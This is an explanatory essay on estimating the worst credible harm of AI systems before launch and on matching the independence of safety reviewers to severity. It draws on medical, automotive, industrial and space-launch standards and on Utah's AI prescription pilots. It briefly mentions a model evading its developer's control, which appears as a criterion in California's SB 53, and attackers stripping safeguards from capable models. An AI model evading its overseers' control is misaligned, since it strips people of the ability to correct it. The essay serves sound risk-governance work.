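# Estimating how much harm an AI system could do before launch, and independent safety review of high-severity systems

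## What severity classification and independent review are for

Severity classification means estimating, before anyone uses an AI system for real work, how severe a harm it could cause, and assigning it to a class on that basis. In an independent safety review, people who did not build the system and do not gain from its launch examine that estimate and the developer's argument for launching. The system's class determines whether it is reviewed and how thoroughly. Skilled reviewers are scarce, so an organisation that tried to review every internal writing aid as thoroughly as a system that can kill someone would soon be unable to review any system thoroughly.

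An error rate doesn't measure how much harm each error can do. A tool that drafts marketing copy and an agent that changes patients' prescriptions might each go wrong in one task out of fifty. When the copywriting tool fails, somebody rewrites a paragraph, or at worst the company apologises for a false claim. When the agent fails, it may write "daily" where the doctor had written "weekly", which can be fatal if the drug is methotrexate, which people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, says the regulator knew of 11 reports of serious poisoning from accidental daily dosing between 2006 and July 2020, and that some overdoses were fatal. *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* describes an older American study that counted 25 deaths and 48 other serious outcomes from methotrexate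 errors over four years, many of them due to daily dosing. These findings did not involve AI, but they show how much harm a small mistake can do in this setting.

Systems close to the imagined agent already exist. Since January 2026, a chatbot from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for Utah residents under a state scheme that waives the usual licensing laws. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that in the first five months the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Even with a perfect sample, the agreement rate would not show how serious the disagreements were, which is the main question. A disagreement might concern a missing detail or a patient at risk of bleeding to death.

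### Hazard, harm, severity and risk

The standard terms come from safety work outside AI. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. An AI agent's ability to send altered orders to a pharmacy is a hazard, and the resulting poisoning of a patient is a harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. It depends partly on whether the victim can recover. The risk lexicon from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, cites European guidelines that grade injuries by reversibility, among other things.

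Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens. ISO/IEC break it into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a harmful event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the agent, those are the number of methotrexate patients who use it, how often it garbles a dose, and whether a pharmacist catches the mistake. Risk combines severity and likelihood. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. Their list of documented harms also includes fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, which don't fit easily into a definition of harm that product engineers wrote with injuries and property in mind.

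Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, a useful figure that can mislead. Suppose the copywriting tool makes 100 mistakes a year and each costs $100 to fix. Its expected harm is $10,000 a year. Now suppose the prescription agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with losses of $10 million (setting aside whether money can measure them). Its expected harm is also $10,000 a year.

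The manager of the copywriting tool will know within weeks whether the estimate was sound, because mistakes turn up about twice a week. The manager of the agent will almost certainly get through the first year without a disaster. That would still happen 99 times in 100 if the true chance of disaster were one in 100, ten times the estimate. Experience therefore does little to correct an error about rare, large harms, and no one can undo the disaster afterwards. Most of the checking for the agent has to come before launch, and it has to examine reasoning as well as a track record.

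Assessors assign a system to a severity class based on its worst credible outcome, which is the most severe harm that a stated, plausible chain of events could produce. They need an explicit rule for excluding implausible chains, because almost any software could kill someone given enough coincidences. Each plausible chain, from a property of the system to an injury or loss in the world, is called a harm pathway.

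An assessor can easily overlook the worst harm a system could do when its usual harms are mild. Nolla Health's app, which began writing first prescriptions for acne in Utah in October 2026, covers only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The company's chief executive argued that such products carry little risk, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. An assessor would also want to consider whether the app could mistake a skin cancer for acne, so that the patient is reassured and stays away from a doctor for a year. This may be too far-fetched to count, but somebody should have to explain why. The answer matters because physicians are due to check a smaller share of prescriptions over time. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before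 they go out and those for the next 400 afterwards, then spot-checks at least 10% a month.

### With and without the safeguards

Inherent severity is an assessor's estimate of how severe the harm from a system could be if the developer's safeguards failed or did not exist. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards. An organisation needs both, because a developer who classifies a system by its residual risk can lower the class by being confident in the safeguards, and so avoid the review that would have tested them.

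Doctronic's pilot shows how the two can change independently. The chatbot works from a pharmacy record of which drugs a patient has collected. That record does not reliably include recent laboratory results or new diagnoses, so the chatbot could renew a drug that a patient's failing kidneys no longer clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this gap almost entirely through the system around the model. Doctronic may renew drugs from a list of about 190 common ones, which excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and having patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill.

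Taking flecainide off the list closes a harm pathway, provided the software cannot send an order for it. The removal might not have changed the system's class, because the blood thinners stay on the list and the Office's screening questions look for signs of bleeding inside the skull. Physician review leaves every pathway open and relies on a person to block harmful orders. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, which would change the residual risk but not the inherent severity. ISO/IEC rank changes to a product's design above guards and warnings for a similar reason, since even well-designed guards can fail and users may ignore instructions.

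Telling a design feature from a safeguard can take some care. Utah's agreement with another refill company, August AI, gives its system no authority to start prescriptions or change doses, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The estimate excludes the methotrexate error if the software has no means of altering a dose, but still includes it if only the contract forbids the change.

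### Models, systems and first deployment

A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as an interface, filters, data connections and permissions. The same language model could be part of both the copywriting tool and the prescription agent, so a severity class applies to a system in a particular setting. But developers of general-purpose models cannot list all the systems that customers will build, so they have to start from what the model can do.

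Timing also matters, because a system's first deployment can come long before its public launch. First deployment means the first use of a system for real work, including use inside the company that built it. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Some systems may never be released, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be used first inside the companies developing them.

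Internal use of an AI system can be more dangerous than public use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe companies running "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and giving internal systems permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching the training of other models. Companies accept weaker safeguards partly because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, which makes some kinds of misuse less likely. But this doesn't reduce the harm the system could do by mistake with its extra permissions, and a review timed for the public launch would come months too late.

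### Testing, auditing and reviewing the safety argument

People often use "testing", "audit" and "review" as if they were interchangeable, and a launch can go wrong in the gaps between them.

Testing shows how a model or system behaves under chosen conditions. A tester might give the prescription agent 10,000 past requests and count the wrong answers. An audit checks whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard, policy or procedure. An auditor might check whether the company verified each patient's identity, as its agreement with the state requires. A safety review assesses whether the whole argument for launching is sound, including the parts that nobody tested and no rule covers. Even if the agent scored perfectly on requests built from pharmacy records and the company followed every procedure, a reviewer could still ask about a patient whose kidneys failed last month, because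 tests built on those records would not include the patient's laboratory results.

Ideally, a safety review examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the agent, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for stable adults renewing listed drugs. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the software cannot order an unlisted drug and that any report of bleeding reaches a physician, each with its test results or records. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that work on the most capable AI has added new types of argument, including the inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the system lacks the capability to do the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry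 in 1965, and engineers traditionally keep them up to date from early development until they retire the system.

A company's frontier safety framework overlaps with a safety case, but it is a policy for all of the company's advanced models, while a safety case contains an argument about one system. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. A framework sets out in advance what their developer will do if a model reaches a given threshold, usually in the form "if the model can do this, then we will add that protection". Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A developer could follow its own framework exactly with the threshold in the wrong place, and an audit against the framework would not detect the mistake, so somebody also has to review the argument. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established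 mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

Utah's pilot of Doctronic gives some idea of what new reviewers can add. Before the launch, the company and several outside clinicians had gone through the drug list and removed the medicines that worried them. The head of the state's medical licensing board told AP that board members learned of the programme from the news, and in March, 11 of them called for the state to halt it. In public comments, members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about heart-rhythm drugs, blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic that were still on the list. HealthDay reported that the state continued the pilot but dropped two drugs. This doesn't prove that the changes saved anyone, but it does show that, after patients had begun using the system, competent people found hazards that an earlier competent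 group had left in.

### The order of the work

The idea that the consequences of failure should determine how thoroughly a system is checked comes from industries such as aviation, medical devices and process plants. Engineers there classify systems by what a failure would do, and the class determines how rigorous the design work and checks must be. Aviation software, for example, is rated from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* holds that frontier AI, in some but not all of its uses, meets the usual definition of a safety-critical system, which is one whose failure could cause deaths or serious property damage.

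For an AI system the work runs in roughly this order, with returns to earlier steps whenever a finding upsets the estimate:

1. Choose a scale, with classes defined clearly enough that two assessors would usually put the same harm in the same place.
2. Estimate the worst credible outcome by tracing harm pathways on the assumption that the safeguards fail.
3. Test the evidence behind the estimate, and ask what it would have missed.
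4. Check the law, which may impose its own categories and duties whatever the organisation's scale says.
5. Have independent reviewers examine the estimate and the safety case at the depth the class calls for, and have them state their assurance level, meaning how much confidence their access, time and methods can support.
6. Decide whether to launch, restrict, delay or refuse. Likelihood and benefits count fully here, so a high severity class does not settle the matter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and easier renewals might prevent some of them.
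7. Review again after a change, such as a new model, a longer drug list or the end of physician checks. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can alter internal systems continuously, with no release date to prompt a fresh look, so the organisation has to settle beforehand which changes reopen the review.

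## Severity scales and the review each level should trigger

An organisation choosing a severity scale for AI can borrow from the scales used for medical software, cars and industrial control systems. These scales differ in how much a low likelihood of harm lowers a system's class, and people now disagree about the same question for AI.

### Medical software

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. Under the version amended in 2015, the manufacturer works out a safety class in three steps:

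1. Could the software contribute to a hazardous situation? If not, it goes in class A.
2. If it could, the manufacturer assumes that the software does fail, and then counts whatever protections exist outside the software. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software still goes in class A.
3. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the worst possible injury decides. A non-serious injury means class B, and death or serious injury means class C.

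The class determines how much the manufacturer has to do and document. For instance, the manufacturer needs a detailed design for every unit of code in class C software, but not in class B software.

Because of the assumption in step 2, nobody can lower a class by claiming the software rarely makes mistakes. A methotrexate error by the imagined prescription agent could kill a patient, so the agent starts in class C however well it scores in tests. But a pharmacist who checks every order is a safeguard outside the software, so if the manufacturer could show that this check makes the risk acceptable, the agent could in principle end up in class A.

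That may be a sensible way to allocate programming effort, but it classifies the agent by its residual risk, and residual risk is a poor basis for deciding which systems get an independent review. An organisation bound by IEC 62304 can keep the official class for compliance and separately record the inherent severity, assessed as if there were no pharmacist.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, gives likelihood a bigger part. Engineers pair each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the pair on three scales:

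- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive, or fatal ones).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 covers situations that fill more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and at C3 fewer than 90% could.

The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but when no rating is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labeled QM, for "quality management", which means the company's ordinary quality process is enough.

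Brake failure on a motorway rates S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which adds up to 10 and gives ASIL D. A fault that could be just as deadly, but only in a very rare situation that almost any driver could handle, rates S3, E1 and C1, which adds up to 5 and gives no ASIL.

Under ISO 26262, as under the medical standard, engineers assume the malfunction will occur and don't estimate how often. They estimate likelihoods only for the road and the driver, and carmakers have a lot of data on both. A developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of situations in which the model might be used.

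Under ISO 26262, engineers rate exposure without considering how many vehicles carry the system, which is also a problem for widely used AI systems. A dangerous situation that might arise in only one chatbot conversation in a million would probably get the lowest exposure rating. If the chatbot holds ten million conversations a day, that situation arises about ten times a day.

### Industrial safety functions

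IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is one of several sector standards related to it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that engineers assign its safety integrity levels, or SILs, to individual safety functions, never to a system as a whole. A safety function is something like a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. Its SIL states how reliably it has to work when needed:

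| SIL | Permitted chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These figures apply to functions needed less than once a year on average. For functions needed more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

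To find the SIL, engineers estimate how often the dangerous event would happen without the safety function, decide how often they could tolerate it, and divide the first number by the second. For example, a hospital might use a simple program to block any order for daily methotrexate. If the prescription agent would send such an order once every two years, and the hospital will tolerate one reaching a patient every 1,000 years, the program has to cut the hazard by a factor of 500. It may therefore miss at most one such order in 500, which is SIL 2.

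Severity affects the required SIL through the tolerable rate. If one fault could poison dozens of patients, the hospital might tolerate it only once in 10,000 years, and the program would need SIL 3. The estimate of how often the agent errs matters just as much. If the hospital's engineers had estimated one bad order every 20 years, a factor of 50 would have been enough, and the program would have needed only SIL 1. An estimate that is ten times too optimistic therefore lowers the requirement by a whole level.

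Organisations can apply the reasoning in IEC 61508 to AI more easily than they can certify an AI system under it. Lundteigen writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. Its requirements are hard for AI to meet, Lundteigen explains, because, for example, an AI system's specification is largely implicit in its training data and nobody can review its code in the ordinary way. IEC (2026) closed the final vote on Part 1 of the third edition on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The committee draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), divides AI software into three classes. It applies in full to class I, and to class II with extra requirements from another document. For class III, it only notes that SILs can apply to the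 hardware the software runs on.

The draft also caps the reliability that anyone may claim for a single complex safety system at one failure in 100,000 demands. This limit is a useful benchmark for AI safeguards. A developer who says that a filter misses one dangerous request in ten million is claiming a failure rate a hundred times lower than the draft allows for a purpose-built shutdown system.

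### How independent the assessor has to be

IEC 61508 also links the level of danger to the choice of assessor. In the 2010 edition the rule is in clause 8.2.18 of Part 1, with its tables 4 and 5, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). A draft by IEC (1997), in which the clause was numbered 8.2.12, shows how it works. For most of a system's life, the minimum depends on the consequences of a failure and nothing else:

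| Typical consequence | Another person | Another department | Another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | Enough | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| B: one death, or serious permanent injury | Enough for familiar designs | Needed for novel or complex designs | No recommendation |
| C: several deaths | Not recommended | Enough for familiar designs | Needed for novel or complex designs |
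| D: very many deaths | Not recommended | Not recommended | Needed |

The draft calls this level of independence "highly recommended", which is slightly weaker than "needed". A company may choose a less independent assessor if it writes down its reasons. It may also use an internal body instead of an outside organisation if that body has separate management and resources and the right skills.

In the two middle rows, the choice depends on whether the company has experience with similar designs, how complex and new the design and technology are, and how standardised the design features are. Most of these factors would count against a system built on a large language model. On a cautious reading, an AI system that could kill one person needs assessors from another department, and one that could kill several needs assessors from another organisation.

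A second table has the same layout but uses SILs 1 to 4 in place of consequences A to D. It covers the stage where engineers design and build the safety system, while the consequence table covers the other stages, including the hazard analysis. This split makes sense, whether or not the drafters intended it for this reason, because engineers derive the SIL from the hazard analysis. If the SIL determined who checked that analysis, a team that underestimated a hazard would also get a less independent checker.

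ISO 26262 deals with the same problem more bluntly. Part 2 of the standard covers what it calls confirmation measures, which are reviews of key documents, audits of the process and an overall safety assessment. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* lists the grades of independence:

- I0 and I1 both mean a different person, but at I0 the check itself is only advisable.
- I2 means someone from another team, with a different direct manager.
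- I3 means someone from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

Under clause 6.4.9 and its table, the overall safety assessment needs I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. But the review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every ASIL, and even when the result is QM. A carmaker can therefore use low exposure to justify a lighter assessment, but only after an independent reviewer has checked the exposure rating.

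Other industries have adapted the scheme. In *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, Sammarco and Fries (2003) use three levels for computer-controlled mining machines and describe each by the injury a failure could cause, from one needing non-emergency treatment to one that threatens life. They highly recommend involving a third party at the highest level. They also highly recommend reassessment every year at the upper two levels and twice a year at the highest.

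Companies often arrange independent assessment too late. Intertek, which sells such assessments, describes firms finding out near the end of a project that their assessors have become part of the delivery team. An AI developer would do better to set a provisional severity class before work begins, while it can still keep some competent people out of the project to assess it.

### Scales for AI, and where "catastrophic" begins

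Most of the industrial scales stop at "very many people killed", or well before it. People who worry about advanced AI want to distinguish a hundred deaths from a million, but they have little history to go on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends sorting both severity and likelihood into coarse bands, for example by order of magnitude. Two assessors who can't agree whether an attack would kill 300 people or 700 can still agree on the band from 100 to 1,000.

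A survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Some levels are very wide. "Substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" covers everything from there up to a million deaths. In the paper's summary of the scale, "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, so anyone adopting the scale would need to assign a level to losses in between, such as $50 billion.

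AI companies and lawmakers have set their thresholds differently. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 both define catastrophic risk partly by numbers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave example figures for what counts as a catastrophe. The 2024 and 2025 versions relied mainly on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 referred to extra expected harm "at severe scale" without giving a number.

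| Source | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
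| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths (example) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (example) |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe scale | No number | No number |

Severity labels don't show how large a harm is, because each source sets its own thresholds. An incident that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe, fall well short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and count only as "substantial" in the expert survey. Companies often revise their frameworks, so an assessor who relies on one of these definitions should record which version it came from.

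SB 53's definition depends on the death toll, but it also requires the harm to arise from a single incident and the model to contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. If a prescription agent killed 60 patients by getting doses wrong, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, even though the families would not consider the harm any less serious. It is also unclear whether 60 such deaths in 60 hospitals would count as one incident. For an internal scale, the sensible rule is to count all the harm that one fault could do before somebody notices and stops it, because software can repeat a mistake in many places at once.

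Developers may have a good reason to leave numbers out of a threshold. Testers can look for a capability before launch, while a death toll depends on what attackers and governments do afterwards. But without a number, a reviewer can't tell whether the developer set the capability threshold in the right place. "Severe scale" could mean 50 deaths or 50,000, and the developer can decide which after seeing the test results.

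### Harms with no common unit

Most of these definitions set thresholds in both deaths and dollars, which implies an exchange rate between them. In the expert survey, "catastrophic" begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The same calculation gives $20 million per death for SB 53 and roughly $100 million for OpenAI, about a thousand times the survey's figure. These ratios affect which systems reach the top class, though presumably nobody meant them as valuations of a life.

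Loss of privacy, legal rights or democratic control is even harder to place on a severity scale. Saeri and colleagues used ten areas of harm and described the less tangible ones in words, giving "authoritarian lock-in" as one example of a catastrophe. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts focused on whatever was easiest to count. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems themselves, so they told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult.

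*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened at Oxford, suggests using scenarios for harms that are hard to quantify. Assessors would choose a representative scenario and place its full realisation in the top tier and partial versions in the tiers below. For a tool that helps officials decide who gets disability benefits, the bottom tier might be a wrong refusal that the claimant can overturn within a week. A higher tier might be thousands of people losing their income for a year with no working appeal, and the top tier might be a government using the tool to cut off its opponents.

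An organisation must then either combine the scales into one total or keep them separate. A total needs weights, and whoever sets them can hide a serious rights problem behind good physical safety scores. Separate scales avoid this if the worst score determines the system's class. Similarly, in IEC 61508's SIL table, the safety function with the highest SIL determines the assessor's minimum independence.

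Classifying a system by its worst score puts one that could cause serious harm in four separate areas in the same class as one that could do so in a single area. It seems better to let reviewers move the first system up a class, with written reasons, than to bring back a weighted total. The record should still keep all the scores, because they help match reviewers to the harms, and a reviewer who knows about drug doses may not be the right person to examine a privacy problem.

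### Should likelihood count?

Caputo and colleagues would base tiers on expected harm, which accounts for likelihood as well as severity. In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. They note that the nuclear and aviation industries estimate both likelihood and severity where they can. These estimates make clear how much risk society is being asked to accept, and they let a developer compare safeguards by how much risk each removes and at what cost.

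They also have a practical argument. An assessor can imagine some way for almost any general-purpose model to contribute to a mass-casualty attack. If severity alone triggers review, every such model may be placed in the top class. Reviewers would then have to divide their time among dozens of systems, and they could no longer use the class to decide which to examine first.

Likelihood is usually easier to argue down than severity. Suppose an attack needs five things to go right for the attacker, and the developer gives each a 20% chance. If the steps are independent, the attack has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of succeeding. If the true figure for each step is 40%, the chance is about 1 in 100. Underestimating each step by a factor of two makes the total too low by a factor of 32. A developer who wants to launch can find a plausible reason to lower each estimate, and an outsider would have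 trouble proving any one of them wrong.

Severity is harder to skew in this way because outsiders can more often check the facts behind it, such as how many patients take a drug and what an overdose does to them. Evidence on likelihood is also thinnest for AI. Engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues note that a neural network doesn't break down into parts with known failure rates. According to IEC's draft third edition, even for ordinary software, the probability of failures caused by design mistakes generally can't be quantified.

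Caputo and colleagues partly accept the point. They criticise capability tests for missing the harm that could follow if safeguards fail. They also write that an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier, whatever safeguards the developer adds, if attackers can remove them, which they judged possible in 2025. In that case, the expected-harm and severity approaches lead to much the same result.

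The severity approach still depends partly on likelihood, because assessors have to judge which chains of events are plausible to identify the worst credible outcome. A developer who can't lower the probability can therefore try to have the whole chain ruled out. The remedy for this weakness is to write the rule for excluding chains before anyone assesses the system, and to have the independent reviewers look at what was excluded.

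On balance, inherent severity should decide whether a system gets an independent review and how independent the reviewers must be. Likelihood can then be considered in the review, where someone other than the developer checks the figures, and again in the launch decision. Carmakers already do something similar when they bring in an independent reviewer for every hazard analysis and use the ASIL to set the later checks. Some systems will get a thorough review and turn out to be fairly safe. That seems acceptable for a class of harm that includes deaths, at least until developers have a better record of predicting how often their systems fail.

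### A sample scale

The table below is an illustration, not an established standard. Its levels of reviewer independence come from the consequence table in IEC 61508, assuming that an AI system counts as novel. Its reassessment intervals are loosely based on the mining recommendations. Each system goes in the class of its most severe credible harm, judged as if it had no safeguards, and a safety buffer moves borderline cases into the higher class.

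| Class | Worst credible outcome | Minimum reviewer | Depth of review | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience, or a loss that is easily made good | None; an outsider samples some class 1 decisions | Short written record of the estimate | After a major change |
| 2 | Temporary injury, or a reversible loss of money, privacy or rights | A person outside the project | Reads the estimate and the test results | After a major change |
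| 3 | One death or permanent injury, or lasting loss of livelihood or liberty for a few people | A department with separate management | Examines the whole safety case and repeats selected tests | Yearly, and after a major change |
| 4 | Several deaths, or lasting loss of livelihood or liberty for thousands | A separate organisation | As class 3, plus its own search for harm pathways and its own tests | Twice a year, and after a major change |
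| 5 | Very many deaths, or lasting damage to a country's democratic institutions | A separate organisation, with a government body supplying information about threats | As class 4, plus an attempt to defeat the safeguards | Twice a year, and after any change in capability or threat |

An organisation adopting a scale like this would have to replace "several" and "very many" with numbers. It might start class 5 at 50 deaths, to match SB 53, or at 1,000. The government's role in class 5 follows a suggestion by Caputo and colleagues, who think governments are better placed than AI companies to judge what malicious groups can do.

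The copywriting tool would normally be in class 1. The acne app would be in class 1 or 2, or in class 3 if the assessor finds it credible that the app could miss a skin cancer that proves fatal. The prescription agent belongs in class 4. Each dosing error harms one patient, which alone would put the agent in class 3, but a faulty update could repeat the error for every methotrexate patient in the system before anyone connects the deaths.

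## How to estimate the worst credible outcome

The worst thing a system could do has no natural limit. Suppose the copywriting tool invents a discount, a crowd turns up to claim it, a fight breaks out, and someone dies. If the victim is a finance minister, the death could set off a banking crisis. Each step is possible, so an assessor can always reach a catastrophe by adding more steps, or justify a low severity class by stopping at the ruined promotion. The British government has had to write a rule for where to stop when assessing national emergencies, and the American government has had to write one for rocket launches. They took different approaches.

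### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Such a scenario can still be fairly likely. The guide puts the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill at 5–25% over five years.

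Older internal guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, shows roughly where officials drew the line. In general, an event needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack could also qualify without any such figure, if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it. (Elsewhere the guidance converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is really one in ten million. It is safer to write a cut-off as "one in so many" than as a percentage.)

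The method went badly wrong for pandemics. The 2019 assessment's scenario for pandemic influenza had 820,000 deaths, while its scenario for a new infectious disease had 200. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, officials modelled the new disease on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and assumed that basic contact tracing would contain it. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures. Some of the gap reflects differences between the two diseases, but only the new-disease estimate assumed that a safeguard would work, and the assessments did not always make such assumptions clear. The Inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable and that leaving it out was a fundamental error.

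The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended using a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible secretariat from 2016 to 2020, had told the Inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have required more staff than the secretariat had. AI developers will also have limited staff, so a short list of quite different scenarios is probably more useful than a long list of similar ones. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) has a sensible test for adding a scenario, which is whether its impacts, or the planning it requires, would be substantially different.

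### The maximum probable loss in space launches

In the United States, a company that launches a rocket has to show that it could pay for the damage if the launch went wrong, usually by buying insurance. The amount depends on the "maximum probable loss", which the US Code of Federal Regulations (*Definitions*) defines as the greatest loss from injury and property damage that is "reasonably expected" to result. A loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million for losses to the public, or 1 in 100,000 for losses to government property and personnel. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, warns in its *Financial Responsibility* guidance that this is not the maximum possible loss.

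The FAA (2021) explained the calculation in a report to Congress. Analysts simulate thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable way the rocket might fail and every moment when a failure might happen. Each accident has a probability and a number of casualties. The analysts then add up the probabilities to get the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.

Suppose the chance of at least one casualty is 1 in 100,000, of at least 40 is 1 in 10 million, and of at least 300 is 1 in 1 billion. The estimate then uses 40 casualties. An accident with 300 is possible, but its probability is below the cut-off. The FAA valued each casualty at $3 million when it wrote the report, so 40 casualties come to $120 million before property damage.

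Two features of this method are worth copying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of maximum probable loss*, the FAA, rather than the company that wants to launch, sets the figure. The analysts also add up all the accidents that could cause a given loss, so nobody can lower the figure by splitting one danger into many small ones. Otherwise, a developer could split "a wrong dose kills patients" into 500 versions, one for each drug, and each might fall below a cut-off that the whole would easily exceed.

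### A rule for AI systems

An AI developer can't simply adopt the American method. The FAA can simulate a failing rocket because it knows how debris falls and where people live, and nobody has a comparable model of everything an AI agent might get wrong. The British tests are easier to apply but leave more to the judgment of whoever writes the scenario. A workable rule could take something from each:

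- Exclude an accident only if there is evidence that its chance is below 1 in 100,000 a year. If nobody can produce the evidence, the pathway stays in.
- Exclude an attack only if intent, capability or vulnerability is missing. Capability here means what the attackers could do with the system's help, since what they can do already would understate the danger.
- Judge the chance over a year of the whole deployment, not per action. An agent that makes 10,000 changes a day makes 3.65 million a year, so an error with a one in ten million chance per change has about a 30% chance of happening within the year.
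- Add together all the variants that lead to the same harm before applying the cut-off.
- Work out the chance as if the safeguards had already failed, because the result is meant to show inherent severity.

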